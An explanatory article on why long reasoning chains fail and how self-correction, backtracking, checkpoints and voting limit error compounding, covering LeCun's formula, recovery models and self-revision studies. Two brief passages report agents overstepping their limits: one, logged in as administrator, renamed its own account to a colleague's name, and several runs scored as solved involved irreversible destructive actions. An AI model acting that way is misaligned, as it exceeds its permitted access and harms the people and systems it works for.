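# Self-correction and backtracking in reasoning models as a limit on error compounding

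## The argument that small errors ruin long chains

A language model self-corrects when it finds and fixes mistakes in its own work. Much of the interest in self-correction comes from the worry that a system could get almost every small step right and still fail at almost every task with thousands of steps, unless something repairs the mistakes along the way. The best-known statement of this worry is a short formula that the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at New York University and Meta, put forward in 2023.

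A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This loop is called autoregressive generation, and it never deletes a token. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes each sampled token as an irrevocable part of the context for every later choice. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. The unit of a chain, or step, may be a token, a line of reasoning or an action such as running a command, and the error rate for one unit is a poor guide to the rate for another.

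### LeCun's formula

LeCun opened with the argument at the debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, which the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held on 24 March 2023. He then set it out in a thread on Twitter, which a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs necessarily err"), reproduces. Picture all possible token sequences as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Let ε be the probability that any given token leaves the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

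P(correct) = (1 − ε)^n.

At an error rate of 1% per token, a chain of 100 tokens succeeds 37% of the time and a chain of 1,000 tokens succeeds 0.004% of the time. LeCun granted in the thread that training can reduce the error rate ε, and that fine-tuning on human feedback may also reduce it. He argued that no amount of training brings it to zero, so the chance of success still falls exponentially with length.

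LeCun has qualified the premises of the argument while keeping its conclusion. In LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, he presented the formula without conditions and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In an interview that year, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". By September 2025 his slide, in LeCun (2025), *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, included the words "assuming independence of errors". In April 2026 he still held that large language models are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), though that view rests on much more than this formula.

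Solving the formula for n gives the longest chain that a model completes at a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − ε).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived this horizon formula from assumptions they credit to LeCun. For small ε the denominator is close to −ε, so the horizon is roughly a constant (0.69 at s = 50%) divided by the error rate.

| Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 10,000 steps | Horizon at 80% success | Horizon at 50% success |
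|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | effectively 0 | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 223 steps | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 2,231 steps | 6,931 steps |

When a model is nearly perfect, a small gain in accuracy cuts its error rate by a large proportion, which lengthens the horizon. Going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step halves the error rate and takes the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138. Another quarter of a percentage point doubles it again, to 277. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress on single-step tests can flatten out while the length of feasible tasks keeps growing exponentially. Razied, a LessWrong commenter whose summary of LeCun's case appears in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same relation, observing that halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat but would "merely"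 double the length of coherent text. They agree on the mathematics but differ on how hard it is to keep halving ε.

### Four premises

The formula describes a real system if the error rate is constant, errors are independent, no error is later corrected, and success requires every step to be right. Some of these premises matter more to the argument than others.

A constant error rate would make the thousandth token as risky as the tenth, but in ordinary text the risk varies from token to token. The token after "the United States of" is close to certain, while one that gives the year of an obscure treaty is not. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend meaningfully on distant context, and argues that the independent-error model fails because it averages over unlike tokens. But averaging does less harm than this suggests. When error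 rates are small, the chance of a flawless chain depends almost entirely on their sum. If 100 of 1,000 tokens each carry a 1% risk of error and the rest carry none, the chain is flawless 37% of the time. Spreading the same total risk evenly, at 0.1% per token, also gives 37%. Uneven risk helps long chains only if the total risk grows more slowly than the length, for example because the second half of a long argument contains fewer hard decisions than the first.

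Independence means that an earlier error leaves the chance of a later one unchanged. This fails in Razied's chess example, where ChatGPT, writing a commentary on a game, states that a player has lost a queen that is still on the board, and its later moves then follow from a position that does not exist. In a milder case from arithmetic, *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) found that two models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately when the earlier digits in their context were correct.

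Whether it matters that errors are independent depends partly on how one defines ε. If ε is the chance that a step is wrong given that every step before it was right, then multiplying the (1 − ε) terms gives the exact probability of a flawless chain, even if errors influence one another, because a chain stops being flawless at its first error regardless of what follows. Independence matters when someone estimates ε as the overall share of wrong tokens. For example, if 1% of tokens are wrong and they come in runs of ten, a run begins at about one token in 1,000, and a 100-token chain is flawless about 90% of the time, instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent.

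The argument depends far more on the premise that nothing repairs an error. A model cannot delete a token, which is easy to confuse with being unable to repair an error, but it can retract wrong words later in the text. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3 the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model continued "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook. On other attempts it carried on with the falsehood, so this anecdote shows that self-correction can happen but not how often. Sawtell-Rickson also raises a fair objection to LeCun's preferred alternative, a world model that predicts the consequences of actions and uses those predictions to plan. Such a model also predicts step by step with some error, so without repair the same arithmetic would apply to it.

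Theorists still assume in their proofs that errors are never repaired. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures how far a generated text is from an acceptable one and assumes that extending two texts never brings them closer together. This is true by definition if the measure is exact token match, because a mismatch at token 5 is still there at token 500. The paper also offers similarity of meaning as a possible measure, but the assumption looks doubtful in that case, because the Llama sentence about Apple moved much closer to the truth once the retraction followed.

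Finally, the argument assumes that success requires every step to be right. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) states the snowballing argument for a prompt with only one correct response, which is the strictest version of this premise. That version fits a long multiplication in a fixed format, but not a proof with a false remark that no later line depends on, or a program with a wrong comment above working code. LeCun's tree of correct answers is less strict because it allows many correct sequences, but this makes it harder to say what counts as an error.

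### What counts as an error

If the tree of correct answers includes texts that make a mistake, retract it and end well, then a text leaves the tree only when it makes a mistake from which it never recovers. This definition makes the no-repair premise true automatically, but ε is then the rate of unrepaired errors, which can't be measured by counting false statements. If any false statement counts as leaving the tree, anyone can count the errors, but the no-repair premise becomes an empirical claim that observation can refute.

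The formula can fit any success rate if the error rate is calculated from it. Suppose a reasoning model reaches the right answer on 80% of problems with chains of 50,000 tokens. Setting (1 − ε)^50,000 = 0.8 gives ε ≈ 0.0000045, or about 4.5 unrepaired errors per million tokens. Because this error rate was derived from the success rate, a defender of the formula cannot use it to explain why the model succeeds so often. If the model had succeeded on 20% of problems, the same calculation would have given about 32 errors per million tokens, and the formula would have fitted just as well.

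Now suppose readers who do not know the outcomes mark an average of 20 false steps per chain, or 400 per million tokens, counting each step at the token where it begins. Without repair, the formula predicts about two successes per billion attempts, but the observed success rate is 80%, so something must be repairing the errors or making them harmless. The formula can be tested only if the definition of an error does not depend on how the chain ends. Measuring success at several lengths helps a little, since the formula fixes the shape of the curve (the 50% horizon must be 3.1 times the 80% horizon), but even a good fit would not show whether ε reflects rare mistakes or frequent mistakes with frequent repairs.

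### Gwern's reply

In 2023, the pseudonymous writer Gwern answered LeCun by pointing out that "inner monologue works", using a name then common for chain of thought. A model can write down a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. The probability of error then rises and falls, whereas in LeCun's account it can only rise. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* records the discussion. *Beyond Exponential Decay* credits Gwern with the point and describes correction in the middle of generation as routine.

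The reply refutes the premise that errors are never repaired, since one clear case of repair is enough, but it establishes less about long chains. The chance that every token so far has been right still falls with each token, by definition, though the chance that the final answer will be right can recover. If a model repairs only some of its errors, the rest may still make its chance of success fall exponentially with length, only more slowly. Gwern allowed for this, writing that generation might well diverge but could not do so for the reason LeCun gave.

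Another participant in the discussion conceded the point about factual errors and defended a different version of the argument, based on how probable a text is under the process behind human writing. If the model differs from that process, the probability of a typical model text of n tokens, divided by that of a typical human text of the same length, shrinks like e^(−nτ), where τ is a fixed mismatch per token. A long generated text is therefore unlike anything in the training data, which has no examples of how to continue it well. This is a known problem in imitation learning, where a system that copies an expert is trained only on situations the expert gets into and never learns how to get out of others.

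The mathematics does not guarantee a positive τ. A model that samples cautiously, favouring the most probable tokens, can produce text that scores as more probable than human writing. *Contra LeCun* makes a more basic objection: an improbable text may be perfectly sensible, and users do not care how probable a text is under human writing. A point about training survives these objections. Razied held that a model would stay coherent for a long time if its training data contained many examples of its own mistakes followed by corrections, but doubted that anyone could assemble enough of them. On this account, the problem is pure imitation, not generating one token at a time. Whether models can learn to recover through some other kind of training is then an empirical question.

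### Kinds of self-correction

"Self-correction" covers several activities, and evidence about one is often of little use in judging another. Suppose a model has written a program with a bug. If it finds the bug just by rereading the code, that is intrinsic self-correction. If a failing test leads it to the bug, it has used external feedback. A proof checker's result or a person's objection is also external feedback. All of these add information that was not in the model's own text, so success with them is weak evidence of what the model can do without them.

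A model may revise an answer after giving it, either on request or in a further round, or it may revise within the chain of thought before it gives any answer. An error that the model corrects within the chain never reaches the user, and a test that scores only final answers counts that chain as a success.

Verification is checking a step or an answer already written, whether or not anything changes as a result. Backtracking is abandoning a line of reasoning and resuming from an earlier point. Resampling is drawing another attempt without diagnosing what went wrong in the last one. Resampling helps only if something can pick out the good attempts. With a perfect checker, five independent attempts at a 100-step chain with a 1% error rate per step raise the success rate from 37% to 90%, but picking one of the five at random leaves it at 37%. Resampling whole chains also does not overcome the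 exponential decline. At 1,000 steps, a model with that error rate would need about 16,000 attempts for an even chance of one flawless chain.

Self-correction is hard to count because a model can check a step without repairing anything. For example, it may write "Wait, let me check that", repeat the same calculation and go on as before. If the step was wrong, the model has now missed the error twice, and otherwise it has only used a few extra tokens. Counting the word "wait" would treat both cases as self-correction.

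Two errors can also cancel. For example, a model asked to multiply −3 by −4 might drop both minus signs and still give the correct answer, 12. The chain fails the standard that every step must be right, even though its answer is correct. The model detected neither error, so it corrected nothing, but anyone who infers recovery from wrong steps followed by a right answer would count this as a recovery.

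A third difficulty comes from search. A model looking for a whole-number solution to an equation tries 3, finds that it fails, and moves on to 4. The model has backtracked without making a mistake, because trying 3 was a sound step. An observer who labels the abandoned branch an error overstates both the error rate and the share of errors that the model repairs. The label should depend on whether the model claimed something false, such as "3 is a solution", or only proposed to try 3. A model that rereads its work may also change a correct step into a wrong one, so these changes should be counted alongside the repairs.

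### Recoverability as a measurement

In a short post, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, the Stanford researcher Brando Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but says experiments need to test whether real systems have constant, independent and unrecoverable errors. He traces the argument to LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), but its opening sections, which propose an architecture, do not contain the formula. The 2023 thread is the safer source for it.

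Miranda proposes fitting two models to data on success at different lengths. One assumes independent errors, and the other has two states, on track and off track, with some chance at each step of switching between them. If the second model, which allows recovery, fits better, he writes, LeCun's argument is still valid as algebra but is "false as a model of the system we actually run". The post gives no data, so it doesn't settle the dispute yet, but it shifts the focus from the generator's design to a quantity that someone could estimate.

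The systems Miranda has in mind include a verifier, such as the checker of the proof language Lean, which gives the model external feedback by accepting or rejecting what it writes, so that it can backtrack or resample. If the recovery model fit such a system well, that would show that the formula does not hold for generator and checker together, but not how much a reasoning model can repair alone. The shape of the curve is also ambiguous, because a mixture of easy and hard problems makes success fall more slowly than a single exponential even if no model ever repairs anything. Chains on the hard problems fail early, and those on the easy ones remain. Separating the two explanations requires directly observing how often a step goes wrong, how often the model gets back on track, and how much of the chain it has used by then.

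## How much recovery changes the arithmetic

LeCun's formula has no term for repair. Adding one takes only a few extra quantities, and the result depends on when errors can be repaired and whether some can never be. The examples here start from an error rate of 1% per step. At that rate, a chain without repair has a half-life of 69 steps, meaning its chance of success halves with every 69 steps added. Figures not attributed to a named paper are original calculations, not measurements, and use round numbers to show how the models behave.

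### One chance to catch each error

Suppose a model checks each step once, straight after writing it, and never looks at it again. The catch rate c is the share of wrong steps that this check notices and repairs. The false-revision rate f is the chance that the check changes a correct step into a wrong one. A step ends up wrong if the model got it wrong and the check missed it, or if the model got it right and the check spoiled it, so the effective error rate is

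ε′ = ε(1 − c) + (1 − ε)f.

A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability (1 − ε′)^n, which is the old formula with a new error rate. With a catch rate of 90% and no false revisions, ε′ is 0.1% and the half-life rises from 69 to 693 steps. That matters a good deal in practice, but the decay is still exponential. A 50% chance of completing a million steps would require a catch rate of 99.993%.

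False revisions quickly reduce the gain, because there are far more correct steps to spoil than wrong ones to repair. If the same check also spoils one correct step in a thousand, the half-life is 348 steps, about half what it was without false revisions. A check with a catch rate of 80% and a false-revision rate of 1% repairs 8 steps in every 1,000 and spoils about 10, so the half-life is 58 steps, shorter than with no checking.

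Checking helps only if cε, the share of steps where it catches an error, exceeds (1 − ε)f, the share where it spoils a correct step. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition for whole answers: the catch rate must exceed the false-revision rate multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that were initially right. This multiplier is 3 when a model is right 75% of the time, 19 at 95%, and 99 at 99%. Because the catch rate cannot exceed 100%, a model with a 1% error rate cannot benefit from a check that spoils more than about 1% of its correct steps. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect and considers it especially relevant to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

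If the error rate falls tenfold, the highest tolerable false-revision rate falls roughly tenfold too. The catch rate may also fall as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits repair into detecting an error, locating it and producing a correct replacement. The success rates of these stages multiply, so a model that succeeds at each stage 90% of the time, given success at the stage before, has a catch rate of 73%. The paper also proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct than the shallower errors of weaker models. If this hypothesis is right, combining the catch rate of current models with the lower error rate of future ones would overestimate the half-life.

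The rates at which a model corrects wrong answers and spoils correct ones can vary widely with its input alone. Reitich had two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, solve 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again after reading the other's worked solutions. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 correct ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. After reading Llama's, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 correct ones, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. In a programming test, the revising model broke 28 of 357 working programs without a helper file from another model and 100 with one. These tests all gave the revising model outside text, so the numbers don't transfer to a model rereading its own work.

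A change in overall accuracy doesn't reveal how often a model repairs wrong answers or how often it spoils correct ones. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 went from 191 to 183 correct answers out of 200 after one round of unaided revision. Reitich calculates that GPT-4 could have spoiled between 8 and 17 correct answers and repaired between none and all of the nine wrong ones, so its catch rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) measures the two separately, and reports that models checking their own reasoning did not reliably recognise correct answers and broke more than they fixed over repeated rounds.

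### Errors that stay repairable

A single chance per error is too pessimistic for a chain of thought, where a model can notice on line 40 a slip that it made on line 12. Suppose instead that the chain is always in one of two states, on track or off track. When it is on track, the next step takes it off with probability ε. When it is off track, each further step brings it back with probability r. This is the recoverable chain that Miranda proposes fitting to data. If p_n is the chance of being on track after n steps, then

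p_(n+1) = (1 − ε)p_n + r(1 − p_n),

and a chain that starts on track follows

p_n = r/(r + ε) + [ε/(r + ε)](1 − r − ε)^n.

The last term shrinks towards zero and leaves r/(r + ε), which is 91% for an error rate of 1% and a recovery chance of 10% per step. The chain is within a tenth of a percentage point of that level after 50 steps and is still there after a million, whereas under the independent-error model the figure is 0.004% after 1,000. The level is 91% because the chain spends an average of 100 steps on track before an error and then 10 steps off track before a repair, so it is on track for about 100 of every 110 steps.

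The remaining 9% consists of errors that the model has not had time to repair when the chain stops. A model that keeps checking after the last productive step can remove most of them. If it checks for 20 more steps, making no new errors and keeping a 10% chance per step of repairing an old one, success rises to about 99%. False revisions do less damage than in the one-chance model because the model can repair them too. A false-revision rate of 1% lowers the plateau from 91% to 83%, but success still levels off instead of decaying as the chain grows.

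This result depends on counting a chain as successful if it is on track at the end. *Convergence Theory for Iterative LLM-Based Neural Architecture Search* (2026) uses the same two-state chain for the tokens of generated code, but counts a sequence as valid only if it contains no errors. The paper shows that, under that definition, the persistence of errors changes a constant in front of the formula but not the decay rate. Both results are correct. After 1,000 steps, a chain with these rates has a 91% chance of being on track and a 0.004% chance of never having left it. The first probability is relevant when only the final result matters, and the second when every step must be correct.

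### Errors that become permanent

The two-state chain assumes that an error can be repaired at any later step, but many can't. An agent may send an email, make a payment or delete a file, and a reasoning model may run out of tokens or submit its answer before it notices its error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. In principle it could have noticed at any point that it had asked the wrong person, but restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account's old name.

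To include such cases, let an unrepaired error become permanent with probability u per step. A chain that is off track now either recovers, stays off track or is lost. The chance of success falls exponentially again, at a rate x per step that solves

x² − (ε + r + u)x + εu = 0,

taking the smaller root. For small u this is close to εu/(ε + r + u). Roughly, ε/(ε + r + u) is the share of surviving chains that are off track at any moment, and u is the chance that such a chain is lost at the next step. With u at 1% and the other rates as before, x is 0.084% and the half-life is about 826 steps.

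| Model, with an error rate of 1% per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 10,000 steps | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 37% | 0.004% | effectively 0 | 69 steps |
| One chance to catch each error (c = 90%, f = 0) | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 steps |
| Errors stay repairable (r = 10%) | 91% | 91% | 91% | none |
| Unrepaired errors can become permanent (r = 10%, u = 1%) | 85% | 40% | 0.02% | 826 steps |

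The last row resembles the one-chance model because each error is eventually either corrected or becomes permanent. The probability of correction is r/(r + u), which is 91% here. This works like the one-chance model's catch rate, but the correction can come at any of many later steps. Reducing u tenfold, to 0.1% per step, lengthens the half-life to about 7,700 steps. As long as the rates stay constant, exponential decay ends only if there are no permanent errors, and other improvements just lengthen the half-life.

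The condition that rates stay constant matters. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), which studies agents that learn without anyone resetting their surroundings, writes the chance of avoiding every irreversible state as a product of (1 − ε_t) terms, where ε_t is the risk at step t. It concludes that such agents inevitably end up in one of those states whenever they cannot completely avoid the hazard. This is too strong, because the risk may fall quickly enough over time. If it is 1% at the first step and falls with the square of the step number, the chance of never making a permanent error is 98.4%. The conclusion does hold if the risk stays above some fixed level, which seems the more natural assumption for an agent that keeps meeting new situations. *REVERSAL-BENCH* also shows that a reset every T steps caps the risk within each stretch. This helps with training, where each stretch can stand alone,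 but not with a single task longer than T, unless the reset keeps the good work and undoes only the damage.

Permanent errors are easy to overlook when only the final result counts. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports between 3 and 14 agent runs that graders scored as solved even though the agent had taken an irreversible, destructive action. Such a run may or may not count as a success, depending on what the task was supposed to leave untouched, so u depends on the definition of success as much as ε does.

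### What repair costs

The success rates so far leave out the price of getting back on track, which depends mostly on how far back the model has to go. Suppose something detects each error the moment it happens, and the model then returns to its last checkpoint, a saved state that is known to be good. Completing a stretch of m steps without an error takes, on average,

[(1 − ε)^(−m) − 1]/ε steps,

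counting the abandoned ones. If a 1,000-step task has no checkpoints and every error means starting again, the average is about 2.3 million steps. These make up some 23,000 attempts, nearly all of which end within the first few hundred steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the same task takes 1,732 steps. With one every 10, it takes 1,057.

Detection is often slower than this. A test suite, for example, runs on a finished piece of code, not on each line as it is written. If errors are detected only at the end of each stretch, the model has to finish every bad stretch before discarding it.

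| Checkpoints in a 1,000-step task (ε = 1%) | Steps needed if detection is instant | Steps needed if detection comes at the end of each stretch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 million | 23 million |
| Every 100 steps | 1,732 | 2,732 |
| Every 10 steps | 1,057 | 1,106 |

Checkpoints reduce both the total work a task takes and how fast that work grows with the task's length. A task ten times as long takes ten times as much work with a checkpoint every 100 steps, but more than 10^45 steps without checkpoints. Having checkpoints at all matters far more than spacing them perfectly. If saving and checking a state takes as much work as *a* steps, the interval that minimizes total work is about √(2*a*/ε) steps. When *a* is five and the error rate ε is 1%, that means a checkpoint roughly every 30 steps, and the whole task takes the equivalent of about 1,340 steps.

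These totals assume a detector that catches every error. If it misses one in ten, the next checkpoint saves the missed error, and going back to that checkpoint restores it. The totals hardly change, but the chance that a 1,000-step chain ends free of errors drops to 36%. Because missed errors are permanent, that chance again decays exponentially with the length of the chain.

The totals also assume that a second attempt has a fresh chance of success, which is doubtful when the plan itself is at fault. Wang and colleagues used the language model Claude to assess 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, one run at a time. By this assessment, restoring the agent's own state to just before the first fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have carried out again. The exact split deserves some caution because it relies on a language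 model's judgments. Wang and colleagues also note that, in current software, an agent restored to a checkpoint can repeat actions it has already completed in the outside world, including payments.

### Revising a whole answer over and over

Often the only available judge is the model that made the error. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work out what happens when such a model revises its answer over repeated rounds. The unit here is a complete answer, and each round of revision corresponds to a step in the two-state chain.

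Let P_con be the chance that a correct answer is still correct after a round, and P_cri the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. In the terms used above, P_con is 1 − f and P_cri is c. If A_t is accuracy after t rounds, then

A_t = P_con·A_(t−1) + P_cri·(1 − A_(t−1)),

and accuracy approaches the limit

L = P_cri/(1 − P_con + P_cri).

Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by P_con − P_cri, so the starting accuracy doesn't affect the limit itself. A model that keeps 95% of its correct answers and repairs 30% of its wrong ones has a limit of 86%. If it starts at 60%, the first round raises it to 69% and the second to 75%. If it starts at 90%, the first round lowers it to 88.5% and the second to 87.5%, and further rounds bring it closer to 86%. The same behaviour therefore counts as successful or harmful self-correction depending on the starting accuracy. Yang and colleagues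 call the limit an upper bound, which is correct only for a model that starts below it.

Measured rates show the effect in real models. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a range of models the same questions twice and recorded how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The table gives their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The limits in the last column were calculated for this report from the measured rates.

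| Model | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after one revision | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers repaired | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 84.0% | 95.6% | 33.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% | 7.5% | 99% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo have the same limit, and revision moves them towards it from opposite sides. Qwen2.5-72B repairs very few of its wrong answers, yet its limit is by far the highest because it almost never spoils a correct one. Encouraging a model to find fault can therefore lower its limit. When prompted to look for errors, Llama3-8B repaired a slightly larger share of its wrong answers on GSM8K (47.9%), but the share of correct answers it kept fell to 77.7%, which lowers the implied limit from 84% to 68%.

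To test the theory, Yang and colleagues measured both rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. The predictions closely matched the observed accuracy over five rounds for a selection of pairings from eight models and eight datasets. They also set the starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, and Llama3-8B reached the same final accuracy each time. When they asked it "Are you sure?", which made it abandon correct answers more readily, its limit dropped below its starting accuracy and its accuracy fell with each round, as the formula predicts.

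The fit is good partly because of how the experiment worked. In each round the model saw only its latest answer, so it could not tell whether it had already tried and rejected an alternative. A chain of thought keeps earlier attempts in context, and the paper states that its theory does not cover long chains of thought. The theory also assumes that every question in a dataset has the same rates. With a checker that never lets the model change a correct answer, P_con is 100% and the formula predicts that accuracy rises to 100%. But if the model can never get one question in ten right, accuracy cannot exceed 90%, however many rounds it runs.

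Yang and colleagues' theory gives the limit of unaided revision for a given pair of rates, but not how far training can raise those rates. They write that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction" because unaided revision can't get past this limit, but that follows only if the two rates are fixed. They had already raised both at once in a 2024 paper by fine-tuning models on examples of keeping correct answers and replacing wrong ones.

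### Voting at every step

Voting draws several independent answers to the same small question and takes the most common one, so it needs no judge. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made every one correctly.

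The system, called MAKER, uses a separate model call for each answer. The prompt contains a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model, gpt-4.1-mini, returns the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program collects answers for one move until some answer has k more votes than any other, then passes that answer to the calls for the next move. The prompt omits the rest of the puzzle's history, so an error in one answer can affect later answers only if that answer wins the vote.

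If a single call is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the winning answer is right with probability

p^k/[p^k + (1 − p)^k].

If a model has a 1% error rate per move, a wrong move wins the vote about once in a million steps with a margin of k = 3, and about once in 100 million with a margin of 4. Each extra vote of margin cuts the error rate 99-fold. The model would solve the whole puzzle 34% of the time with a margin of 3 and 99% with a margin of 4. Success still falls exponentially with length for any fixed margin, but the margin needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps n to offset this, so total computation grows in proportion to n ln n. Meyerson and colleagues used a margin of 3 with gpt-4.1-mini, which erred on the order of once in 1,000 moves for responses of normal length.

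This depends on very small steps. If each call had to produce m moves, a vote for the right answer would require all m to be right, and few answers would match. By the paper's formula, the cost rises by a factor of roughly p^−(m−1), where p is the chance that a single move is right. At a 1% error rate, calls of 100 moves cost about 2.7 times as much as calls of one move, and calls of 1,000 moves cost about 23,000 times as much. These figures understate the cost of longer calls, because the formula assumes that only one wrong answer competes with the right one, and longer answers can go wrong in more ways. The program must also be able to tell whether two answers agree. In Hanoi it can compare them symbol by symbol, because the given strategy allows exactly one correct move in each position, but two correct paragraphs of a legal argument would almost never match symbol for symbol.

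Voting also requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one. To help ensure this, MAKER discards any response that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, often because the model had got stuck in a loop. With these filters, nearly every move was settled after a few votes, but move 10,241 took 18 rounds. In some of the wrong responses, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one, and it did this often enough to keep the vote close.

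The experiment is strong evidence that a token generator with a persistent error rate can take part in a flawless process of a million steps. It is weak evidence about self-correction, because no call in it detects a mistake or backtracks. People supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and a conventional program did the counting. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may have no such division, or none that is practical to find.

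Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, show that the method breaks down on a puzzle that looks no harder. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n coloured pieces change places along a row by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They again gave the model a winning strategy and one call per move. With voting, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle 76% of the time at n = 11, which takes 143 moves, but only 16% of the time at n = 12, which takes 168. These chains are thousands of times shorter than the Hanoi one. Voting failed because the errors clustered on a few hard moves, which o4-mini got wrong more than half the time. On such moves, more votes can make the right answer less likely to win. If the right answer has a 45% chance and a single wrong answer has a 55% chance, the right one wins 35% of the time with a margin of 3 and 12% of the time with a margin of 10.

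Most of these errors were copying slips. The model would choose the right move, then leave one piece out of a long row of identical ones when writing down the new position. The next call cannot repair the slip because it receives only the damaged board, with nothing to check it against. Pushkin and Abbé call this a "no-recovery bottleneck". It results from the system's design. Isolating each step protects it from earlier confusion, but also discards the information needed to notice and repair an earlier mistake.

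Their remedy is to give the model a little more context. When the votes on a move disagree, the model plays out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The program discards any continuation that contradicts the moves already made and tallies the disputed move in the rest. A move that the model often gets wrong when it comes first can be easier when it comes later in a sequence. In the puzzle with n = 15, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right 50% of the time when it came first, 74% when the model started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles at n = 13, a size at which voting on isolated moves had failed. Each solution took about 7 million tokens, or some 36,000 per move.

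## Why earlier language models failed to correct themselves

In early 2023, several groups reported that language models gave better answers if they criticised their first attempt and tried again. Later that year, researchers at Google DeepMind found that the gains disappeared when the models had to decide for themselves whether an answer needed changing. None of the models in that study was a reasoning model, and all are now several generations old, but the study is still useful for showing where self-correction failed. The models fixed some wrong answers but also changed too many right answers to wrong ones.

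### Revising answers without help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested intrinsic self-correction on the school maths problems of GSM8K, the five-option multiple-choice questions of CommonSenseQA, and HotpotQA, whose questions require a model to combine several facts. In response to three successive prompts, each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again in light of the review. A second round repeated the last two steps. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the full sets of 1,319 maths problems and 1,221 commonsense questions, and the other models answered 200 of each. The table gives the percentage of whole answers that were correct.

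| Model | GSM8K, first answer | After one round | After two rounds | CommonSenseQA, first answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

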